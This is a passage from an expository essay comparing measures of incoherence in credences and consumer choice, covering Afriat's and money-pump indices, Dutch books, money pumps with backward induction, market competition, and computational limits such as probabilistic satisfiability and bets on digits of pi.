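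For an event and its complement, Konek shows that such a move exists if the two rules are similar enough. His argument doesn't require convexity, so it covers some cases that De Bona and Staffel's does not, such as the spherical rule, which scores a credence q by dividing the credence given to the truth by √(q² + (1 − q)²) and subtracting the result from 1. But the spherical and logarithmic rules can conflict. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 in an event and 0.2 in its complement. A small change is sure to improve its logarithmic score only if the second credence falls by more than about 0.89 times as much as the first. To be sure of improving its spherical score, the second must fall by less than about 0.85 times as much. No small change meets both conditions, so if one rule measures accuracy and the other guidance, the agent can't be sure of improving both by a small change.

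## Whether the measures rank agents in the same order

Two reasonable scoring rules can disagree about which small change would improve an agent's credences. The indices for purchases disagree more widely, and one can give an agent a perfect score while another gives it nearly the worst possible. These disagreements matter to the case for extractable loss because, if the loss measures incoherence well, a plainly less coherent agent should lose more.

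### The weakest link

Echenique and colleagues constructed an extreme case with three purchases, whose prices and quantities depend on a small number δ. When δ is 0.1, the purchases are:

- At prices (10, 0.1), the agent buys (0.01, 0) for 0.1.
- At prices (0.1, 10), it buys about 0.0099 of each good for 0.1.
- At prices (1, 1), it buys (1, 0) for 1.

At the first prices, the second bundle would have cost 0.1, the same as the first. At the second prices, the third bundle would have cost 0.1, the same as the second. At the third prices, the first bundle would have cost only 0.01, while the third cost 1. The three purchases therefore form a cycle with two ties, and an arbitrageur who trades around it gains nothing in the first two rounds and 0.99 in the third. The agent spent 1.2 in total, so the MPI is 0.99/1.2 = 0.825. In general, the MPI is (1 − δ²)/(1 + 2δ), which approaches 1 as δ shrinks.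 Yet the CCEI is 1, because every cycle in these data contains a tie, and any e below 1 removes the ties.

For a single cycle, both indices are computed from the share of its spending that the agent would have saved at each step by buying the next bundle instead. The MPI is the average of these shares, weighted by spending, while 1 − CCEI is the smallest of them. Here the shares are 0, 0 and 0.99. Echenique and colleagues object to breaking a cycle where this share is smallest because the CCEI would still be 1 if the last share were 0.01. They note that Varian's version has the same fault, since values of eₜ very close to 1 also remove this violation.

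In this example, the agent must have strange tastes for a tiny mistake at the weakest link to explain the whole cycle, as a defender of the CCEI might suggest. Suppose the agent has a utility function under which it never overspent by more than 1 per cent. Then its first purchase must be at least as good as the second bundle reduced by 1 per cent, which would have cost 0.099, and its second purchase must be at least as good as (0.99, 0). So cutting the second bundle by 1 per cent takes the agent from something at least as good as 0.99 units of good 1 to something no better than 0.01 units. Unless that small cut makes the agent much worse off, it hardly cares whether it has a hundredth of a unit or nearly a whole one. But it paid 1 for a whole unit when a hundredth would have cost 0.01. That purchase counts as efficient under the CCEI because the whole unit is still slightly better.

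The MPI is also sensitive to small price changes here. If good 2 had cost 0.101 instead of 0.1 at the first purchase, and good 1 had cost 0.101 instead of 0.1 at the second, the choices would have satisfied GARP and the MPI would have dropped from 0.825 to zero. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* shows that no index can avoid both faults, and the MPI, like the Houtman-Maks index, is one of those that jump. If many agents' records lie close to such ties, their ranking will depend heavily on which kind of index the researcher picks.

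### How often the two indices disagree in practice

Echenique and colleagues also compared the MPI with 1 − CCEI in their grocery data. The correlation was 0.78 for cycles of two purchases, 0.63 for cycles of three and 0.52 for cycles of four. Their approximations for longer cycles gave correlations of 0.24 for five purchases and −0.44 for six. The last figure was negative because of just two observations.

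As a rough guide, if the two scores had a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.78 would mean that the indices put 79 per cent of pairs of agents in the same order. A correlation of 0.52 would reduce this to 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated scores.

The decline is about what we would expect when comparing a minimum with an average. If the agent spent the same amount at each step, and the saving shares were independent and spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlations for cycles of two, three and four purchases would be 0.87, 0.77 and 0.71. If small savings were much more common than large ones (an exponential distribution), the correlations would be 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50. The grocery figures lie between these two sets, so they are not evidence that households behave differently in longer cycles.

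For cycles of two purchases, 1 − CCEI averaged 2.6 per cent and the MPI averaged 6.2 per cent. If households spent roughly equal amounts on both purchases, the larger saving in a typical contradiction, which the CCEI does not count, was about 9.8 per cent, nearly four times the smaller one.

When there are several cycles, the CCEI depends only on the worst one. Echenique cites a 2018 study by Opatrny that found low scores often result from a single observation. An index can therefore understate each contradiction and still overstate the incoherence of an agent that contradicts itself only once.

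### Alice and Bob

In Echenique's example of this, two shoppers, Alice and Bob, each have two conflicting preferences, which he calls Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde. Under the Hyde preference, the shopper spends 10 per cent of the budget on good 1 and 90 per cent on good 2, whatever the prices. The Jekyll preference reverses these shares. Both shoppers have 1 to spend in each of ten periods. Prices are (1/3, 1) in odd periods and (1/2, 1/2) in even periods.

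Alice follows Hyde in the first nine periods and Jekyll in the tenth. Bob follows Hyde in odd periods and Jekyll in even ones. Alice seems clearly more coherent than Bob.

In odd periods both buy (0.3, 0.9). When Jekyll shops in an even period, the purchase is (1.8, 0.2). The second bundle would have cost 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 at the odd-period prices, and the first would have cost 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.6 at the even-period prices. The cycle's cost ratios are therefore 0.8 and 0.6, which give a CCEI of 0.8 and an MPI of (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. Alice buys (0.2, 1.8) in the other even periods, which creates no worse contradiction. Bob has 25 two-purchase cycles and Alice has five, but all thirty are equally severe, so the mean, median and maximum severity of these cycles are the same for both shoppers.

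Other measures do separate them:

| Measure | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| MPI, two-purchase cycles | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Varian's index, sum of squared shortfalls (1 − eₜ)² | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Varian's index, sum of shortfalls 1 − eₜ | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Houtman-Maks index | 9 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 |
| Constrained total money pump, from spending of 10 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Dropping Alice's last purchase leaves nine that fit the Hyde preference. Each of Bob's odd-period purchases contradicts each of his even-period ones, so a consistent set can include at most five of his purchases.

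The constrained total money pump is 0.6 for Alice because the arbitrageur can swap her one Jekyll bundle with a bundle from an odd period, earning 0.2 in one round and 0.4 in the other. He can do this five times with Bob, for a total of 3. Allowing rounds that lose money would not raise either total, so the unconstrained measure of Lanier and colleagues gives the same figures.

Varian's index falls in between. The smallest repair for Alice lowers eₜ to about 0.6 for her last purchase, and the smallest for Bob lowers it to about 0.8 for five purchases. Squaring the shortfalls makes one large adjustment count almost as much as five small ones, so Alice and Bob score almost the same. Polisson and Quah observe that the CCEI can be seen as just one way to aggregate the efficiency numbers of separate purchases, and this example shows how much the choice of aggregate matters.

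The example of Alice and Bob is therefore a good argument against scoring an agent by its worst or average cycle, but not against using extractable loss, because an arbitrageur who trades with both shoppers for all ten periods takes five times as much from Bob.

### Preferences that grow further apart while the scores improve

Echenique's main example is harder to answer. There are four goods and two periods, with prices (2, 3, 1, 1) in the first and (1, 1, 2, 3) in the second. In the first period, the agent spends a share ½ + θ of its budget on good 1 and ½ − θ on good 2. In the second, it spends the same shares on goods 3 and 4. (Echenique also has the agent spend a tiny amount on the other goods, so that it always values having more of everything. The figures below leave this out.)

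If the agent has 1 to spend each time, its first bundle would have cost

(½ + θ)/2 + (½ − θ)/3 = 5/12 + θ/6

at the second prices, and its second bundle would have cost the same at the first prices. This is the CCEI, and the MPI is 1 minus it.

Echenique measures how unstable the agent's preferences are by the straight-line distance between its two lists of spending shares, √(1 + 4θ²). The distance is 1 for an agent that divides its budget equally (θ = 0) and 1.28 for one that divides it 90 to 10 (θ = 0.4), so the second agent is less stable by this measure. But the second agent is more consistent according to the CCEI (0.483 against 0.417), the MPI (0.517 against 0.583) and the total money pump (1.03 against 1.17). The Houtman-Maks index is 1 out of 2 for both. Echenique points out that combining the two purchases differently would not remove the disagreement, because their cost ratios rise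 together.

But straight-line distance is a questionable standard. None of these agents buys any of the same goods in both periods, so the absolute differences between its shares add up to 2, the largest possible value, for every θ. The straight-line distance grows only because the agent concentrates its spending on fewer goods. The distance also depends on how finely we classify the goods. An agent that spends everything on apples and then everything on pears has a distance of 1.41. If we count red and green apples as different goods, do the same for pears, and assume the agent splits its spending equally between the colours, the distance drops to 1, though the agent's behaviour is the same.

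By the sum of differences, all of Echenique's agents are equally unstable, so his example contains no reversal. But a small change restores it. At the same prices, suppose Carol spends 95 per cent of her budget on good 2 and 5 per cent on good 4, then swaps the shares in the second period. Dan spends everything on good 1 and then everything on good 3. Dan's preferences are further apart than Carol's by the straight-line distance (1.41 against 1.27), the sum of differences (2 against 1.8) and the largest difference (1 against 0.9). Yet he is less incoherent than Carol by both the CCEI (0.5 against 0.467) and the MPI (0.5 against 0.533). Echenique's conclusion is therefore right, although his own example depends on a doubtful measure of distance.

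Carol scores worse because the goods she switches between change in price by a factor of three, while Dan's change by a factor of two. Her changes of mind are smaller but cost her more. Her worse score is correct as a measure of what her inconsistency cost her, but misleading as a description of her, because part of the difference between her score and Dan's comes from the market.

One might also question whether an index should measure instability. Echenique calls it the canonical model of irrational choice, since sufficiently unstable preferences can explain any data. But instability doesn't cause every contradiction. Dziewulski's agent, which cannot tell similar bundles apart, has stable preferences and still violates GARP.

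The earlier argument by Echenique and his co-authors that bigger changes of taste produce bigger money pumps also has a limit. Suppose an agent would buy x under one preference and x̂ under the other at the same prices. If it switches from the first to the second as prices change by a small amount ε in the direction ∇p, the arbitrageur's profit is approximately

ε ∇p · (x̂ − x).

This formula counts only the part of the jump that lines up with the change in prices, so a larger jump in another direction can yield less or nothing.

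### Dependence on the budgets

Bob's score depends on which preference he happens to have when he faces each budget. Suppose he alternates between the same two preferences and faces the same ten budgets, but Jekyll shops in the odd periods and Hyde in the even ones. He then buys (2.7, 0.1) at prices (1/3, 1) and (0.2, 1.8) at prices (1/2, 1/2). The second bundle would have cost 1.87 at the odd-period prices, and the first would have cost 1.4 at the even-period prices. He could not afford the other bundle in either case, so his choices satisfy GARP and he gets a perfect score on every measure in the table.

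A long record with varied prices reduces this problem. Suppose each set of prices occurs at random in half of all periods, and an agent independently follows Jekyll with probability q, where q is at most one half. The arbitrageur can profit only from the Jekyll purchases at prices (1/2, 1/2), and he earns 0.6 on each by exchanging it for a Hyde purchase at the other prices. In the long run he therefore takes 0.3q of the agent's spending, which is 3 per cent for an agent that follows Jekyll a tenth of the time, as Alice does, and 15 per cent for one that does so half the time, as Bob does. The loss is then proportional to how often the agent departs from its usual preference, as it should be in a good measure.

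This works only because both agents face the same prices. If the agent in the running example had bought the same two bundles at prices (1.4, 1.6) and (1.6, 1.4), it would have spent 4.6 each time, while the other bundle would have cost 4.4. Its CCEI would be 0.957 instead of 0.8, and its MPI 0.043 instead of 0.2. A researcher who compared shoppers in two towns could therefore mistake unstable prices in one town for incoherent shoppers. An experimenter can give everyone the same budgets, but in field data it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from the agent's choices and how much from the prices it faced.

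The ranking can also depend on the units. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Measuring Rationality*, found that the correlation between a rationality score and characteristics such as income or education can change sign when the score is measured in dollars instead of as a percentage of spending. For example, a household that spends $1,000 and wastes 4 per cent loses $40, while one that spends $300 and wastes 6 per cent loses $18. The finding that poorer households in the grocery data had larger money pumps is based on percentages and might not hold in dollars.

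Echenique also warns against regressions that treat every rise of 0.05 in the CCEI as equal, because a rise from 0.5 to 0.55 may reflect a very different change in behaviour than a rise from 0.8 to 0.85 does.

### Partial rankings and several indices

More recent theoretical work has not settled on a single index. Mononen, in *Computing and comparing measures of rationality*, says it is unclear which measure to use in applications and introduces variants meant to connect the measures. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) compares agents whose choices are partly random. It turns an agent's choice frequencies into a family of ordinary choice rules, one for each value of a parameter λ between 0 and 1, and compares two agents at every λ. This gives only a partial ordering, which leaves some agents unranked relative to each other, but it avoids deciding how much one kind of failure should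 count against another.

Echenique advises reporting several indices and explaining the strengths and weaknesses of each. Sometimes the choice of index makes little difference. For example, *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* estimates how much more of other drinks American households would need to make up for a 25 per cent cut in their soda, and gets broadly similar answers with Afriat's, Varian's and the Houtman-Maks indices.

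Agreement between indices is weak evidence that a ranking is right when the indices share a source of error. The CCEI, Varian's index, the MPI and the total money pump all rank Carol or Dan, whichever has the less stable preferences, as the more coherent, because all four depend on the same price changes. Adding a fifth index based on cost ratios would not reveal the problem. Researchers would learn more by calculating how each agent would have scored with the same preferences at other prices, which they can do in a simulation but rarely from a record of purchases.

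## Whether exploitability in theory costs an agent anything

An arbitrageur could take a larger share of Carol's spending than of Dan's. But no arbitrageur traded with either of them, and Echenique and colleagues call the arbitrageur in their index fictional. Why should a loss that never happened count against an agent?

There are two main answers. On the literal reading, incoherence is bad because an incoherent agent can lose money. The forum post *Money pumping* says that departing from expected utility theory "is bad for your wealth". On the diagnostic reading, which comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a sure loss only reveals an inconsistency the agent already had, which would be a fault even if nobody ever exploited it.

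### The sure loss as a symptom

Skyrms illustrates the diagnostic reading with a horse race. An agent puts a value of one ounce of gold on a contract that pays a pound if Stewball wins, and the same value on a similar contract for Molly. But it puts a value of four ounces on a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins. An opponent can buy the two separate contracts from the agent for two ounces and sell it the combined one for four. The payouts cancel whichever horse wins, so the opponent gains two ounces.

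The two separate contracts together pay the same as the combined one, so the agent has valued the same thing at two ounces and at four, depending on how it was described. Ramsey wrote in 1926 that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". Skyrms considers Ramsey's opponent only a "dramatic device". Hájek quotes a similar view from Brad Armendt, who calls the real fault "divided-mind inconsistency".

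This reading answers several objections. Critics have said that the agent may never meet a clever enough opponent, or that it shouldn't let the opponent choose which side of each bet to take. Skyrms replies that these are objections to the dramatic device. He answers the bus ticket case, where two small prizes are worth more together than separately, in a similar way. If we measure payoffs in utility instead of money, they add up by definition. He compares the objection to claiming that arithmetic is wrong because a quart of water and a quart of alcohol make less than two quarts of fluid. But the loss is then an amount of utility, which no arbitrageur could collect.

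The diagnostic reading still needs a reason why the size of the loss should measure the inconsistency, since a small inconsistency can produce a large loss. For credences, a good explanation is that the loss on a fixed set of bets equals the amount by which the agent's valuations disagree. The agent in the horse race loses two ounces because its two valuations of the same thing differ by two ounces. If it had valued the combined contract at 2.1 ounces, it would have lost only 0.1 ounces.

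This also explains why Schervish and colleagues divide the loss by the size of the bets, since larger stakes don't make the agent's prices more inconsistent. The division is harder to justify on the literal reading, because an agent that loses 2,000 is worse off than an equally wealthy one that loses 2, even if the second lost a larger share of its stakes.

However, the size of a disagreement may be a poor guide to the reasoning that caused it. Two agents might both overlook the connection between the separate and combined contracts, and one might price the combined contract at 4 and the other at 2.1. They made the same mistake, but the first loses twenty times as much. Hájek asks whether such an oversight is an inconsistency at all or only a failure to see every logical consequence of one's opinions. For purchases, the link between loss and inconsistency is even weaker, because the arbitrageur's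 profit also depends on market prices, as it did for Carol and Dan.

### Whether an agent should worry about meeting an arbitrageur

The literal reading needs more than the possibility of a loss. Hájek points out that you might die painfully in Venice if you go there, and can't if you stay away. This is a weak reason to stay away, because a sensible traveller also considers how likely such a death is. Similarly, an agent that is unlikely to meet an arbitrageur has little to fear from its incoherence.

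Hájek notes, though, that the opponent could be a fool or a kindly benefactor who offers the same losing bets by accident. But then someone could also offer the reverse bets by accident. The agent with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.4 in no rain loses 0.1 when it buys both bets at its own prices. If someone instead buys both bets from it at those prices, it receives 1.1 and pays out 1, so it gains 0.1 for sure.

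Hájek generalizes this point in other work. Reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain, so an agent is open to a sure loss exactly when it is open to a sure gain. Anyone who treats the possibility of a sure loss as a reason to be coherent must explain why the possibility of a sure gain isn't an equally good reason to be incoherent.

Hájek accepts the reply that agents trade at prices better than fair as well as at fair ones. A coherent agent with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would buy both bets for a total of 0.9 and gain 0.1 for sure. Any agent can therefore make sure gains, while only incoherent agents accept sure losses. This restores the asymmetry, but it doesn't show that an incoherent agent will lose money on balance, which depends on the people it meets. Skyrms imagines a bookmaker who knows that his only customer will always run the Dutch book in reverse,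 and who would therefore profit by posting incoherent odds. On the diagnostic reading, it doesn't matter whether the agent gains or loses, because the gain of 0.1 shows the same disagreement between prices as the loss.

It is also hard to explain on the literal reading why *sure* losses are special. As Hájek says, it is better to lose a penny for certain than to have a 99.9 per cent chance of losing a million dollars. A coherent agent with badly mistaken credences can accept bets of the second kind. Someone who cares only about money should therefore care about expected losses in general, including those from incoherence.

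Even a real financial loss might not show that anything is wrong with the agent's beliefs. David Christensen imagines police who torture anyone whose credences violate the laws of probability. The victims would have a strong practical reason to be coherent, but the torture would not be evidence that their opinions were unreasonable.

### Refusing the next trade

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a fig and a fig to an apple. An arbitrageur offers it a fig for its apple, then a pear for the fig, then an apple for the pear, charging a small fee each time. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that the agent may see the pattern and refuse the next trade. Even if it prefers an apple to a pear when it considers only those two, it needn't want to pay to get back an apple it has just paid to trade away.

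*On Money Pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) examines what a money pump requires of the agent. Schick's objection shows that cyclic preferences are not enough. The agent must also like each new item enough to pay for it, its preferences must not change because of the trades it has already made, and it must take each offer without considering what will follow.

An agent can avoid this pump by looking ahead. If a refusal ends the trading, the agent can use *backward induction*, working out its last choice first. It knows that if it ever holds the pear, it will pay for the apple. Accepting the pear would therefore leave it with an apple, and it prefers the fig, so it will refuse the second offer. It can then accept the first offer, paying one fee for a fig that it prefers to the apple. *Money Pumps* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about George, an agent with cyclic preferences who is well informed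 and uses backward induction. But Wlodek Rabinowicz designed another pump that exploits George because he reasons this way.

Johan Gustafsson has defended money pump arguments with pumps of this second kind, including a simple one that he designed with Rabinowicz. In the simple pump, applied to the three fruits, the agent starts with an apple and the arbitrageur makes up to three offers. The trading ends if the agent accepts one.

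1. The agent can pay a small fee to keep its apple.
2. If it refuses, it can exchange the apple for a pear.
3. If it refuses again, it can exchange the apple for a fig.

At the last offer, the agent would take the fig because it prefers a fig to an apple. At the second offer, it would therefore choose between a pear now and a fig later, and it would take the pear. At the first offer, it chooses between paying the fee to keep the apple and ending up with a pear, and it prefers to pay. If it had refused all three offers, it would have kept the apple without paying.

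This is a strong reply to Schick, because the agent pays as a result of seeing the pattern. It also avoids a common worry about backward induction, that the agent must assume it will choose rationally later even after it has chosen irrationally. Here the rational choice at every stage ends the trading, so the agent never needs that assumption.

An agent that could commit itself to refusing all three offers would avoid being exploited. Without that ability, it isn't clear that paying is the irrational step. Hájek describes a parallel dispute about agents that revise their credences over time. Patrick Maher, developing an argument of Isaac Levi's, analysed whether such an agent would foresee the Dutch book. Skyrms showed how the opponent could still make it lose, and Maher replied that accepting a sure loss is not always irrational, but that choosing an option is irrational if another available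 option is better whatever happens. By that standard, paying to keep the apple is reasonable, since the agent knows it would otherwise end up with a pear. The fault is in the preferences that would lead it to take the pear, as the diagnostic reading holds.

The reply does less to support extractable loss as a measure. In the ordinary pump, an agent that never looks ahead pays three fees in each round and can keep paying. In the second pump, an agent that has the same preferences but looks ahead pays one fee, which is at most what it would pay to have an apple instead of a pear. The loss therefore depends on the agent's preferences, its foresight, and its opponent, who may lack the computing power to find a profitable scheme. The profits calculated from purchase records don't account for the agent's foresight or the opponent's ability. They are what an arbitrageur would have made if the agent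 had kept buying the same bundles while he traded with it.

### When competition protects an incoherent agent

Arbitrageurs may also have to compete. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, works through a case with three days of consumption. Each day, the agent gives consumption on later days half the weight of consumption on that day. On day 1, it wrongly expects that on day 2 it will weight days 2 and 3 equally.

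The agent starts with 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. Its utility each day is the logarithm of what it consumes. On each of the first two days, a single arbitrageur offers it a trade that it judges at the time will leave it no worse off. The table compares the result with the outcome in a competitive market, where units for different days trade one for one.

| Consumption on days 1, 2 and 3 | Single arbitrageur | Competitive market |
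|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The agent ends up with less on every day when it trades with the single arbitrageur, losing about 0.33 of its 6 units, or 5.6 per cent, in total. In the competitive market it changes its mind just as much but loses nothing, because it trades at market prices and its total stays at 6. Laibson also shows that the single arbitrageur couldn't take anything if the agent correctly predicted its own choice on day 2.

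The protection is quite general. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) allow consumers to have any beliefs about their own future behaviour and any *time-separable* preferences (the value of consumption on one day doesn't depend on consumption on another). They prove that in competitive equilibrium no consumer takes part in a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives another condition on preferences that can replace time-separability. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that with transaction costs, Dutch books are plausible only when agents misjudge their own future behaviour.

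Laibson and Yariv's theorem shows that competition can prevent money-pumping without making anyone more coherent. They conclude that the absence of Dutch books doesn't distinguish standard preferences from non-standard ones. This undermines a common inference, made by some economists, that preferences that would allow pumping must be rare because we seldom see people being pumped for money. The forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* describes months of puzzlement at being unable to find a convincing example, given that people demonstrably have cyclic preferences. The theorem offers one explanation, at least for preferences that change over time.

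Incoherence can also harm an agent when there is no Dutch book. Suppose the same agent starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units. In a competitive market it again ends up with 3, 2 and 1. Its total is still 6, so nobody has extracted anything. But by the agent's own standards on each of the three days, the outcome is worse than what it started with. Its incoherence has harmed it although no arbitrageur made a profit, so a measure based only on what others take from the agent would miss the harm.

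Competition also gives less protection against mistakes about the goods themselves. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who ask one earlier buyer of a lottery ticket how it turned out, and buy if that person did well. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and pays 10 with probability 0.1, so that it is worth 1 on average. A tenth of those who ask will hear from a winner and buy a ticket, losing 1 each on average. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit such people through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. A measure of sure loss would not count the loss in the lottery example, because a buyer might win.

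There is evidence that sellers profit from presenting the same price in a different form. Hossain and Morgan ran 80 eBay auctions, reported by Laibson, in which revenue including shipping was $2.60 higher when shipping cost $3.99 than when it was free ($10.14 versus $7.54). Bidders who cared only about the total would have lowered their bids by the full shipping charge. This looks like the dependence on an offer's form that Ramsey called absurd, although the bidders may not have noticed the charge.

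### Whether exploitation is a reason for repair

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that the threat of exploitation gives artificial agents that can modify themselves a reason to fix incoherent preferences. The argument is sound, but the resources an agent should put into fixing them depend on how much it would otherwise lose, not on the most that anyone could take from it.

Suppose an arbitrageur could take 100 a year from an agent, but there is only a 2 per cent chance each year that one will. The expected loss is 2 a year, so a repair that costs 10 a year isn't worth buying just to prevent it. The maximum loss of 100 sets an upper limit on what protection could be worth. It may also affect the probability of exploitation, because arbitrageurs who look for victims will prefer those with more to lose. But two agents with the same maximum loss can still face very different probabilities of exploitation,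 and so have very different reasons to protect themselves.

Laibson's model of bank fees, from his work with Xavier Gabaix, gives an example of a loss that people actually suffer. Suppose an account costs a bank 100 a year to run, and half of its customers each run up 90 a year in fees that they didn't foresee. Competition forces the bank to pass on that income, so it charges only 55 for the account. The unwary customers each pay 145 in total, while those who know about the fees pay 55 and avoid them through effort worth, say, another 10.

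An unwary customer would therefore save 80 a year by learning about the fees, and should be willing to pay up to that amount for the knowledge. But no bank has a reason to provide it. If a rival explained the fees and charged 100 upfront, the customers it educated would stay with their current bank, avoid the fees and pay 65. Laibson calls this the "curse of education". So the agent may have to arrange its own repair, even in a competitive market.

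The agent with cyclic preferences could also avoid exploitation without changing its preferences, and this may be easier. It could refuse to deal with strangers, or bind itself never to pay for something it already has. If it does change its preferences, the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to change one rather than another. Reversing any one of the three would break the cycle, but each reversal leaves it with a different favourite fruit.

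An agent may also have a reason to fix its incoherence when there is no arbitrageur. In Lanier and colleagues' example of two purchases, the agent overpaid by 2 at ordinary market prices, if it didn't care which bundle it got first. The agent in the horse race might meet an honest dealer who sells the separate contracts for one ounce each and the combined one for three. Since it values the combined contract at four ounces, it might well buy that one for three ounces when it could have had the same thing for two. It would then lose one ounce, whereas an arbitrageur could have taken two. If the dealer charged more than four ounces for the combined contract, the agent would lose nothing.

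## How limits on computation change what counts as exploitable

The measures described so far assume an arbitrageur who can work out every consequence of an agent's prices. A real opponent may not be able to, and the agent may not have been able to either. This raises the question of whether a measure should count losses that only an opponent with unlimited computing power could inflict. The choice hardly matters for purchase records, because their contradictions are easy to find, but for credences it can change which of two agents ranks as more incoherent.

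### Contradictions that are easy or hard to find

A computer can quickly test whether a list of purchases violates GARP, and anyone can check the resulting money pump by adding up a few prices. The Houtman-Maks index is NP-hard to compute, but an arbitrageur doesn't need it to make a profit.

Deciding whether credences in logically complex sentences are coherent is called *probabilistic satisfiability* (PSAT), and George Boole studied an early version of the problem. The task is to find a probability distribution over the possible states that produces the agent's credences. With 30 basic propositions, there can be more than a billion states.

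De Bona and Finger report that PSAT is NP-complete when the credences are rational numbers. This means that a solution is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Solutions to PSAT are quick to check because, if m credences are coherent, some distribution over at most m + 1 states produces them. An agent with 50 coherent credences can prove their coherence by listing at most 51 states and their probabilities. Finding a solution is hard because PSAT includes ordinary satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. An agent with a credence of 1 in every condition on the list is coherent exactly when the conditions can all hold at once.

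Suppose an agent is certain of each of 100 conditions, but at most 99 of them can hold together. For each condition, the arbitrageur sells the agent a bet that costs 1 and pays 1 if the condition holds. He collects 100 and pays out at most 99, so he gains at least 1. The bets are simple, but to know that they form a Dutch book, he must know that no state satisfies all 100 conditions, and nobody has a general method of proving this without a search that may be impossibly long.

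Large cases are often manageable in practice, but more computing power cannot make an agent coherent over all of mathematics. The forum post *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* points out that no computable function assigns probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction. Any agent that computes its credences in all such sentences is therefore open to some Dutch book.

### A distant digit of π

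Two agents assign credences to a decimal digit of π so far out that nobody has computed it. Agent A gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1, and agent B gives each a credence of 0.3. A's response to its ignorance seems sensible, while B has made an obvious mistake.

Suppose first that the arbitrageur knows the digit. He can buy the bet on it from A for 0.1 and collect 1, a gain of 0.9. The same bet costs 0.3 from B, so he gains 0.7. He can also sell bets on the nine wrong digits, but he gains only 0.1 on each from A and 0.3 on each from B. The neutral/sum rate divides his gain by the sum of the stakes, so he does best with only the bet on the right digit. The neutral/maximum rate limits only the largest stake, so he uses all ten bets and gains 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8 from A and 0.7 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.4 from B.

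Now suppose he knows only that exactly one digit is right. He can't make a sure gain from A, whose credences add up to 1. But he can sell B all ten bets for 3 and pay out 1, gaining 2, or 0.2 per unit of stake.

| What the arbitrageur knows | Rate | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit | Neutral/sum | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The digit | Neutral/maximum | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Only that one digit is right | Neutral/sum | 0 | 0.2 |
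| Only that one digit is right | Neutral/maximum | 0 | 2 |

By the neutral/sum rate, A is more incoherent than B against the first opponent but perfectly coherent against the second. The rate therefore depends on both the agent's credences and what the opponent knows.

An opponent who knew tomorrow's weather could also take money from an agent with a credence of 0.7 in rain. That agent is not incoherent by de Finetti's criterion, because it rains in some possible states and not in others. But the digit is the same in every state, so ignorance of it, like any ignorance about mathematics, counts as incoherence.

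When the opponent knows the digit, neither rate is lowest for the sensible response to ignorance, which is a credence of 0.1 in each digit. If an agent has the same credence x in all ten digits, its neutral/sum rate is the larger of x and 1 − x, which is lowest at x = 0.5, and its neutral/maximum rate is 1 + 8x, which is lowest at x = 0. The squared-error penalty is (1 − x)² + 9x², which is lowest at x = 0.1. It is 0.9 for A and 1.3 for B, so it ranks them correctly even though it compares both with the true answer. But it still penalizes A for not knowing something A had no practical way to find out.

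### Savage's challenge

The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem in 1967. According to Seidenfeld and colleagues, he noted that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for "the cost of thinking", and suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox. Seidenfeld and colleagues interpret the challenge as how to represent uncertainty so that an agent can learn from calculation alone.

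One response weakens the logical rules that credences must obey, so that an agent need not recognize every consequence of what it believes. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that people's ignorance need not fit the weaker rules any better, and that these proposals don't explain how the agent should make decisions. Ian Hacking's version lets the agent determine which possibilities to consider, but then it is unclear what still counts as incoherent.

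Another response uses I. J. Good's device of an assistant who withholds information. Suppose a statistician knows that π begins 3.14159 and wants the next digit. A random point in a circle has a probability of 2/π of landing in the largest square that fits inside it. Her assistant draws 10¹⁶ random points and tells her how many landed in a certain region, but not that the region is this square. She can then estimate the proportion as an ordinary unknown and remain coherent. She becomes more than 99.9 per cent sure that it lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990, and the assistant, who knows that it equals 2/π, infers that the next digit is 2. One drawback is that she must not learn what the region is. It is also unclear how, in general, she could describe what she has overlooked precisely enough for the assistant to find a suitable substitute.

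Seidenfeld and colleagues propose instead to "concede that uncertainty about math/logic is incoherent" and to measure that incoherence with the neutral rate. The statistician can then know what the region is and still apply Bayes's rule to the results. If she starts by treating all proportions as equally likely, her prevision for 2/π is 0.5, and her neutral rate equals her error, about 0.137. If 60 of the first 100 points land in the square, her prevision becomes 61/102, or about 0.598, and her rate falls to about 0.039. The rate approaches zero as the number of points grows.

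This explains well how an agent can learn by calculating, but it answers Savage's question about the effort of calculating less well. The rate doesn't show whether the next calculation is worth doing, and the statistician can't work out her own rate without knowing 2/π. The rate also doesn't always reflect learning. An agent that uses calculation to narrow the digit of π down to two candidates, and gives each a credence of 0.5, has a neutral/sum rate of 0.5, the same as an agent that has calculated nothing and gives each of the ten digits a credence of 0.5.

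### Limiting which bets the opponent can combine

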